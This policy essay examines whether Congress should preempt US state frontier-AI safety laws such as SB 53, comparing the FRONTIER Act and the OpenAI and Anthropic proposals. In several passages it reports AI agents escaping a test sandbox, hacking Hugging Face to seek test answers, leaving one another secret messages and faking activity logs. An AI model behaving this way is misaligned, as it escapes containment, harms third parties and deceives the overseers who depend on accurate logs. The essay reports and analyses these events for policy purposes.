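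Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications, and the order does not add AI development to its remit. The Federal Trade Commission could use a policy statement to tell companies how it interprets its own statute, but courts would not have to treat the statement as law.

A threat to withhold federal money can be more persuasive, because a legislature may drop a bill rather than find out in court whether the threat is lawful. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program, which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. Congress can attach conditions to its grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the spending. It did not make AI policy a condition of this program, so a state that lost funds over its AI law could argue that the Commerce Department had no power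 to add one. The Senate's 2025 compromise would have put a similar condition into the statute, which is legally safer.

Congress might also displace state laws without mentioning them. Jung thinks a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell could do this. The bill would make CAISI permanent and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices for AI. In Jung's view, those agencies could then occupy the whole field of AI regulation, leaving states no room. This seems optimistic, because voluntary practices are weak evidence that Congress has taken over a field. Courts usually infer that it has when federal rules are so thorough that state rules would get in the way, as with the construction and operation of nuclear power plants.

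### The Great American AI Act

The June 2026 discussion draft was the first serious attempt to trade preemption for federal safety rules. It would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. In return, large frontier developers would have owed the federal government much the same duties that the state laws impose. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", and said that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

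In some ways the draft was stricter than the state laws it would have replaced. Every six months, large developers would have had to bring in a federally licensed outside organisation to check their compliance and judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines this phrase to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the state laws has a test like this. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

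But it was not clear what would happen if the outside auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. Bullock notes that CAISI could have penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired one and handed over its records might have been free to ignore the auditor's advice.

The biggest dispute was over how many state laws the draft would override. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Laws on the use and sale of AI would have survived, but many laws affect both development and use or sale. For example, a state might forbid companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That law applies to a product already on the market, but if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain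 the model, a company could argue that the law really regulates development.

Bullock expects that courts would often accept such arguments, citing the slaughterhouse case. On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's replacement law and some California privacy rules. It might also have overridden several states' laws on children's chatbots. Trahan's office itself listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. These laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the draft contained nothing comparable to replace them.

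Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already started an advertising campaign against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did too little to justify overriding the states. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not even be a basis for productive discussion. Anthropic asked for preemption to be read narrowly, with doubts resolved in favour of the states.

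Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. The main worry was that it would block laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the case for regulating them may be more obvious.

### Matching what Congress takes away to what it provides

The most common objection to preemption is that it leaves a gap wherever federal rules are weaker than the state rules they displace. The moratorium would have displaced state rules without putting any federal rules in their place. The June draft would have left smaller gaps. For example, its definition of a critical safety incident left out dangerous deception by a model, which the state laws cover. Unless the deception also amounted to a loss of control or a failure of safeguards, nobody would have had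 to report it, and no state could have required a report for three years.

The obvious remedy is for Congress to preempt only the state laws it replaces. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock suggests roughly this exchange. If Congress passes whistleblower protections and transparency rules for frontier developers, it can override state laws on those two subjects only. A more thorough federal system would justify wider preemption, but federal rules on frontier safety would not justify canceling state laws on self-driving cars.

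Obernolte and Trahan moved a long way towards a single federal law in July, after seven weeks of comments. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors, and their rules for companies and people that use AI. The summary describes the preemption clause as a bar on "new" obligations, but it also names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets, which suggests the clause would cover laws already in force.

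| | Existing state laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
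| Outside review | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Every six months, by a licensed organisation | Yearly audit; continuing assessment by a licensed organisation for the very largest |
| Reports of dangerous deception by a model | Required | Not listed | Required |
| State law displaced | None | Any law specifically regulating model development | Frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |

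*Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights the shorter reporting deadline, among other changes. The new spending test also matters because the federal bill would cover a laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million, while the state laws' framework duty would not.

The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power that no state has claimed, to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either in a hearing and then in court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The bill would thus establish a legal procedure in place of the improvised export controls that Anthropic had encountered.

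The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption, endorsed the new bill, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the earlier version and still wanted some changes, but praised the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

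The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could still leave gaps. It would not require large developers to publish a federal framework until a year after the bill became law, whereas SB 53 already requires them to publish a framework. If preemption began on the day of signing, companies could go up to a year without an enforceable framework. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties begin.

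The bill would let Commerce officials raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. They are supposed to take account of advances in efficiency, but such advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If dangerous models began to appear below that threshold, the department would have to wait for Congress to lower it, and whether a state could step in would depend on how courts understood "frontier AI".

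And equal wording does not guarantee equal enforcement. The case for federal rules rests on the federal government's superior expertise, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gives the new office that would write and enforce them a single line, in its definitions. The office's head would answer to the Secretary of Commerce, currently Howard Lutnick, who has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal duties themselves, which is probably the bill's best protection against an unwilling department. But they could not write the detailed rules, and weak minimum requirements would leave them little to enforce.

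Supporters of the bill can reply that the states also have little capacity, and that a modest federal office can grow. Bullock makes a similar argument about the June draft, saying that even if the department did a poor job at first, the legal authority would be there when a government wanted to use it. This is a persuasive reason to create the office, but a less persuasive reason to take away the states' powers before the office has shown that it works.

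### The position in December 2026

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with Trahan and four other members from both parties. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" and only a first step, but said that Congress needed a bill that could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, it was one of dozens of AI bills that members had introduced in the two chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

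Neither the June draft nor its successor has become law. On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

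Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Londono (2026), writing for Cato in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects its members to want heavy-handed regulation but notes that Trump can veto it. Londono sees this as an opening for a light-touch law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

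The elections have probably made a bare moratorium impossible, since Democratic leaders would have no reason to bring one to a vote. A strong federal law without preemption is still not much easier to pass, because the president who would have to sign it has spent a year trying to override the states. A bill that combines strong federal rules with preemption has the best chance of getting past both Democratic leaders and the president. Democrats can now demand more in exchange for preemption than Trahan could in June, but they can also wait, because the state laws stay in force as long as Congress does nothing.

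## The case for matching state laws that Congress later adopts

In 2026 OpenAI built a political strategy around the state laws. Chris Lehane, who wrote the 2025 letter to Newsom, calls it "reverse federalism". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described it as a backup plan. The industry's push for friendly federal legislation was struggling, so Lehane was persuading Democratic-led states to pass laws that would advance a national framework.

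Under this plan, several large states pass closely matching laws. The main developers sell to the whole country, so the shared rules soon work as national ones. Congress then enacts them and stops states from regulating the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states could build a "de facto national standard" this way, and hoped it would lead to an American-led international standard.

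Matching state laws give people enforceable protections without waiting for Congress. Developers face similar duties everywhere, but each state can still take them to court. Congress also gets a text that several legislatures have already accepted.

There are signs that this approach is working. Crowell & Moring concluded in July 2026 that the three states had created "essentially a national framework". That month Lehane named three core elements for states to agree on: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Eight days later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers the same three subjects.

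OpenAI's claim that the states have tested these ideas is weaker. The company made it on June 2 in its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). California's law, the only one then in force, had taken effect just five months earlier. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. States also learn less by copying each other than by trying different things. If one state relied on private auditors and another sent its own inspectors, Congress could compare the results.

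### What changed after the 2025 letter

Under the 2025 proposal, a company could have met California's requirements by signing another framework. Under the blueprint, the duties in state laws would become the basis of federal law, and companies would have to carry them out. OpenAI mentions the European code only as one of the existing building blocks.

The company's position on audits also changed. Lehane's 2025 rule would have excused signatories from the annual audit then in SB 53. The blueprint would require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. It would also make federal testing mandatory for the most capable models, whereas companies could previously have agreed to testing in return for relief from state law.

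OpenAI still wants to end up with one standard, and it still wants federal experts with access to classified information to do the testing.

### The June 2026 blueprint

The blueprint starts with a minimum set of duties. Companies would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, put "appropriate safeguards" in place and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable;
- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports;
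- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large frontier developers;
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
- refrain from punishing employees who report serious concerns.

The severe risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", though OpenAI does not say how large these would be.

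As written, the first duty goes further than the state laws, which let a company decide how much protection to promise. But somebody has to define "severe" and "appropriate". In a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, an analyst points out that no agreed methods exist for measuring several of these risks. The analyst compares the problem to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled how to define an incident that companies must report.

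OpenAI also proposes making CAISI a permanent agency, with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty.

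Suppose Congress gave CAISI 30 days to test each model, and four developers submitted models in a month when CAISI had enough staff to test two. The other two models could go on sale on day 31, with no findings to publish. The Institute for Security and Technology analyst therefore argues that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test. But without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. Letting CAISI extend the deadline once, for a model that had shown specific warning signs, would probably be better than either a fixed deadline or no deadline.

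OpenAI's refusal to let CAISI block a release is harder to assess. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who liked having a civilian agency do mostly unclassified tests because it would keep testing from becoming a licensing system. Mowshowitz thinks the formal power may matter less than it seems, because a sufficiently alarming result would push the government to act with or without specific authority. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic, ten days after OpenAI published the blueprint, suggests he is right. It also strengthens the case for a formal power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

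A company that released a model after CAISI had publicly called it dangerous would take a big legal risk only if the law gave victims a good claim. In its blueprint, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors", so passing an evaluation would not excuse a company from all responsibility. The rules could still include narrower protections, but OpenAI did not specify any.

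In the last step of OpenAI's plan, once the federal framework is "in place", Congress would override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on matters such as child safety, electricity and AI education. OpenAI did not say whether "in place" means that Congress has passed the law or that the new system is working. Those could be several years apart, because CAISI would have to hire people and develop tests before it could evaluate anything. The Institute for Security and Technology analyst thinks the plan's main hazard is a gap between the end of the state rules and the start of working federal ones.

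### OpenAI's endorsements in Illinois and California

In April 2026, OpenAI was backing SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability if their models caused a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

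Both companies then testified for SB 315, the bill that became law. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that OpenAI again presented the bill as part of an effort to create a national standard. Whatever its reasons for changing course, OpenAI ended up supporting the strictest of the three state laws.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. In July, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards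 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it was asking the state to impose expensive requirements on its competitors as well as itself.

On September 9, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and Newsom signed all of them.

| Bill | What it does | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems | September 9 |
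| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, with standards for their independence | September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Limits minors' use of companion chatbots and requires safety plans | September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Makes gene synthesis companies screen their customers and orders | September 30 |

The endorsements are better evidence that OpenAI changed its mind than that it influenced the legislation. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed two of them the day Lehane's post appeared. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

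SB 813 and AB 1405 are the two bills most relevant to frontier safety. They give California a way to identify qualified auditors but do not restore the annual audit that lawmakers had cut from SB 53. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both, arguing that a California-specific system could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI had made a similar objection in 2025, but this time Lehane wrote that the company would prefer federal rules for independent assessments and that California could start without them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom also called for "robust, national regulations" when signing the two bills.

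### Where Anthropic differs

Anthropic published its own proposal on June 10, eight days after OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) summarised its main demand as a "rigorous" federal law before any preemption. Both companies supported SB 315, want outsiders to check developers' work, and would accept preemption in some circumstances. Anthropic's framework (2026) differs from OpenAI's mostly in how much power it would give governments.

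| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | CAISI evaluates the most capable models | Developers test their own models, and independent evaluators regularly give their own view of the risks |
| Power over unsafe models | CAISI recommends changes but cannot block a release | Options include fines, bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
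| When Congress may override states | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Only if federal rules match or exceed the strongest measures Anthropic proposes |
| What Congress may override | State laws on the same frontier safety risks | State laws on the specific functions that Congress chooses to take over |
| Effect of compliance on liability | No blanket safe harbours | No immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law |

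Anthropic's condition for preemption is demanding but not entirely clear. The company says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it describes the powers to do this as "possible approaches" and says policymakers could begin with something lighter. It is therefore uncertain whether Anthropic would consider a federal law without a blocking power strong enough to justify overriding the states.

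To limit overreach, Anthropic suggests that an agency might have to go to court before imposing a penalty or ban, and might be able to act only on listed violations. One of these would be a finding by an evaluator, or by the developer itself, that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not ban a model simply because its officials disagreed with the evaluators and the developer.

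Anthropic's proposals are sometimes weaker than state law. Its framework would give companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. It would also let Congress override state reporting rules that are closely tied to the federal system. If Congress adopted the framework as written, companies in New York and Illinois could therefore get 12 more days to report. Because Anthropic is also a regulated company, legislators have as much reason to check its drafting as OpenAI's.

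### Is SB 53 strong enough to copy?

In November 2025, months before OpenAI published its blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using SB 53 as a national standard. The group thought the law was a good first step for transparency but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework.

Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises. ARI expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. In a September 2026 complaint, for example, the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the earlier complaint about OpenAI's coding model, alleged that the company had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model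 releases*. It is much harder for an outsider to notice that a company has stopped following an internal security procedure than to notice a missing document.

SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the promises, so a company can commit to very little and later drop even that. The law includes no power to respond to an emergency. ARI says that a company which discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty to reduce it. This is slightly overstated, because the company may have promised in its framework to act.

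ARI argues that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a weak law fairly easily, while Congress may take years to make even a change that everyone supports. The same inadequate text would therefore do more harm as a federal law than as a state law, especially if states could no longer add to it.

The blueprint's annual audits would answer most of the objection about verification, and its duty to adopt "appropriate safeguards" is a vague start on minimum standards. But OpenAI did not propose an emergency power. ARI considers it necessary to have an agency that can change which developers the law covers and what they must report. OpenAI wants institutions that can "update standards over time", but it did not ask for an agency with those powers.

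### Who would improve the template?

OpenAI generally replies to such criticism that the three state laws should be the foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". Some critics doubt this reply because it comes from OpenAI. Gizmodo described the state campaign as part of an effort by AI companies to "work the refs". A company that helps several states write matching laws can influence the eventual federal law much more than if it only lobbied Congress.

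Illinois's law is stricter than California's, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. Lehane's July post gives more cause for concern. In it, he treats the provisions in state bills other than the three core elements as things legislators add to win votes. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three, although OpenAI wants it in federal law, so a legislature that used them as its template would leave it out.

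In the same post, Lehane warned of "policy creep", in which states add requirements until their laws no longer match, and "mission creep", in which they take on national security work or highly technical reviews. States are poorly placed to do that work, but a legislature could read the warning as advice to copy the first draft and add nothing. By September, however, he was telling states to "raise the bar" and said that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

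The two statements are compatible if all the states strengthen their requirements together. In practice one state has to go first, and its law will then differ from the others. Illinois went first in requiring audits, which OpenAI now counts among the core elements. There is no obvious way to tell in advance which additions are policy creep and which will become part of the standard.

Once Congress preempted the states, only federal law could improve the rules. OpenAI's June blueprint included a duty to report incidents with deployed models, which would not ordinarily cover a model that breaks out while the company is still testing it. In August, after its own models had broken out during testing, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. If Congress had enacted the blueprint in June with preemption in force, California could not have adopted that requirement,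 because it would have regulated the same frontier safety risks. Under Anthropic's narrower clause, California could have adopted it unless Congress had already taken over that particular subject.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's offer could be the basis of an acceptable deal, but feared that Congress would water down laws that were already weak compromises and then never return to the subject. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, also liked much of the blueprint but was very wary of accepting preemption.

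California is working on AI safety rules that go beyond SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop them (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main recommendations, which were released on November 18. The state would write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing both during training and after release. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement.

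These are still only recommendations, but they go far beyond the three elements Lehane wanted states to agree on, and some look like what he called mission creep. OpenAI may share some of the aims. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there was reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If California turns the recommendations into law, OpenAI will have to decide whether to ask other states to match it or ask Congress to overrule it.

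## The case for states keeping their own safety rules

Defenders of state AI laws don't want states to give up their rules before a federal law exists, or in return for one that stops states from going further. They include Encode, a sponsor of SB 53; the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group in Washington; and attorneys general from both parties. Few of them object to Congress passing a law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said he would prefer one.

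### No federal law to defer to

A state that deferred in December 2026 would replace enforceable duties with voluntary ones, because the federal government offers only testing agreements and a scheme for early access to models.

The administration's attempts to override state laws have not filled the gap either. None of them is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The privacy group EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing a similar move by the Federal Communications Commission, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

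Many state politicians say they are legislating only because the federal government has not. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that more than 260 state legislators opposed the 2025 moratorium. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* reports that Governor Pritzker complained of a federal "lack of leadership" when he signed the Illinois law.

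Another version of this argument, meant for the industry, is that modest state laws protect developers from something worse. *The Safe Harbor Trap* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who warned Congress that an accident without federal rules in place could lead to "really really extreme over-regulation." California's experience gives this argument little support. The state had a modest law when OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, and four months later its governor released recommendations that included emergency shutdown orders.

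These arguments give states good reason not to defer yet, but they would no longer apply once Congress passed a serious safety law. A state that wanted to keep stricter rules after that would need other reasons.

### How quickly states can change a law

California enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Nine months later, Illinois adopted a similar law that also requires annual audits. Congress has debated AI safety throughout that time without passing a general safety law.

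Speed matters most when a law turns out to have a gap, and SB 53 had a large one. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the internet, and they escaped through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

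State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Lawmakers had set that threshold in late amendments to SB 53, which narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, a model escaping its developer's control counts as such an incident only if it causes a death or an injury.

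California responded fairly quickly, with a hearing within weeks, an order from Newsom in September to develop new safety rules, and the recommendations in November. But in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that California still needed to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. States act faster than Congress, but not necessarily fast enough to keep up with the models.

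States can also weaken a law quickly. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90% before the act took effect, and Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination five weeks after xAI sued.

### Several enforcers instead of one

If a single federal office enforced the safety rules, a new president could change its priorities, or a company could focus its lobbying on that office. Dozens of state attorneys general who answer to different voters would be much harder to win over.

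The aftermath of the Hugging Face hack is good evidence for leaving oversight with many states, because OpenAI could not have ended all the resulting inquiries by persuading one official. The Pennsylvania Attorney General reported in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had demanded an explanation from the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. Both attorneys general are Republicans, and neither of their states has a frontier safety law. California Attorney General Bonta, a Democrat, served his own subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

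Alabama and Pennsylvania had to rely on their general laws, however, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left general laws in place. Supporters of preemption can therefore argue that states would keep most of the powers they used after the hack. Defenders of SB 53 can reply that specific duties make those general powers more useful, because an attorney general can check a company's conduct against the safety promises it must publish.

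Having many enforcers also does little good if the industry has already weakened the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. New York and Illinois then followed California's text closely, including most of its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A company that wins a concession in the first state may therefore get it in the next two without lobbying again.

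### State laws as a source of evidence

Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in regulating AI. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting to learn more leaves the public unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by letting companies design their own precautions while making them disclose enough for the government to check those precautions. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto called this approach "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

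SB 53 has already shown that a reporting duty that begins only when somebody is hurt will miss escapes and break-ins that ought to serve as warnings. Congress can use this lesson to write a broader rule.

Most of the other evidence is not yet public. Developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish them. The office will begin releasing anonymised summaries only in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Other states cannot learn much from unpublished reports, so California could make its experiment much more useful by publishing more detail, with trade secrets and security information removed.

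### Can a state judge what it receives?

California can enforce SB 53 without a laboratory, because its job is to make sure that companies publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Lehane objected in 2025 that states lack the classified information needed for some safety reviews, but SB 53 does not require California to do those reviews.

That is enough to answer Lehane, but it makes enforcement sound easier than it is. Officials who want to enforce the law have to answer some questions that are much harder than others.

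| Question for the state | What officials need to answer it |
|---|---|
| Has the company published its framework? | Access to its website |
| Does the law cover the company? | Its revenue and the computing power it used for training |
| Did it follow its framework? | Internal records and test results, and someone who can interpret them |
| Did it have to report an incident? | System logs and an account of what the model did |
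| Are its precautions good enough? | Expertise close to the developer's own, and for some risks classified information |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was known to be large. That is well below Brookings' estimate that the law covers five to eight companies. The gap matters because California must prove that a company was a large frontier developer before penalising it for breaking its own framework, and the computing power behind a model is often not public.

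The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what checking a developer's promise involves. The Midas Project doubted OpenAI's claim that the model could not work independently for long periods, partly because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own, as Nolan reported. To settle this, the attorney general would have to interpret the framework, obtain OpenAI's test results and find an expert to judge the quality of the tests. Courts regularly handle technical disputes like this, and probably no one would need a security clearance.

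The Hugging Face hack was a harder case than Snow's answer suggests. SB 53's duty to report dangerous deception applies even if nobody is hurt, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so that exception may not apply. Mission Local reports that the evaluation group METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which is at least close to the deception the law describes. OpenAI could reply that everything happened during an evaluation, or that the episode did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. METR's report came out in late August, after Snow had given the state's view, so his office may have ruled the incident out before it knew the most relevant facts.

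More staff would help. The Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for events such as earthquakes and wildfires, and LawAI argues that both it and the attorney general need access to specialist expertise. The attorney general has planned to hire an AI expert and technologists to help with investigations, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has moved to the emergency office. Two others are now at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can presumably pay a lot more than the state.

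Employees can supply some of the missing knowledge. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. If the company has broken no law, the act protects reports of catastrophic danger only from employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that the act excludes contractors, although developers often use them to test models. It also calls the $10,000 fine for retaliation "meagre", though a whistleblower can sue for damages.

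The state does have one advantage over outside experts. It can subpoena documents, and a company cannot write limits into a subpoena as it can into an agreement with researchers. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the hack, but limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

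A company can resist a subpoena, however. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Even so, his office says OpenAI admitted to it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California probably would not have learned this from SB 53's incident reports alone.

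Lehane's objection will become stronger if California adopts the November recommendations. A state that can order a company to shut down a model has to judge whether the model is dangerous, and for biological weapons that judgment may well depend on classified tests. California would then need help from federal evaluators, but it could accept that help without giving up its own power to act.

### Enforcement since January 2026

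Neither California nor the companies covered by SB 53 have published a count of incident reports, and by early December 2026 the state had announced no penalty under the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The Midas Project has publicly alleged two violations, one over GPT-5.3-Codex and one over the Astra models. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the first especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

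The lack of penalties might mean that companies are obeying the law, that the law demands too little for anyone to break it, or that companies are breaking it and nobody has noticed. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the record so far is not strong evidence for either side.

In the state's biggest case, Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. He asked the court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

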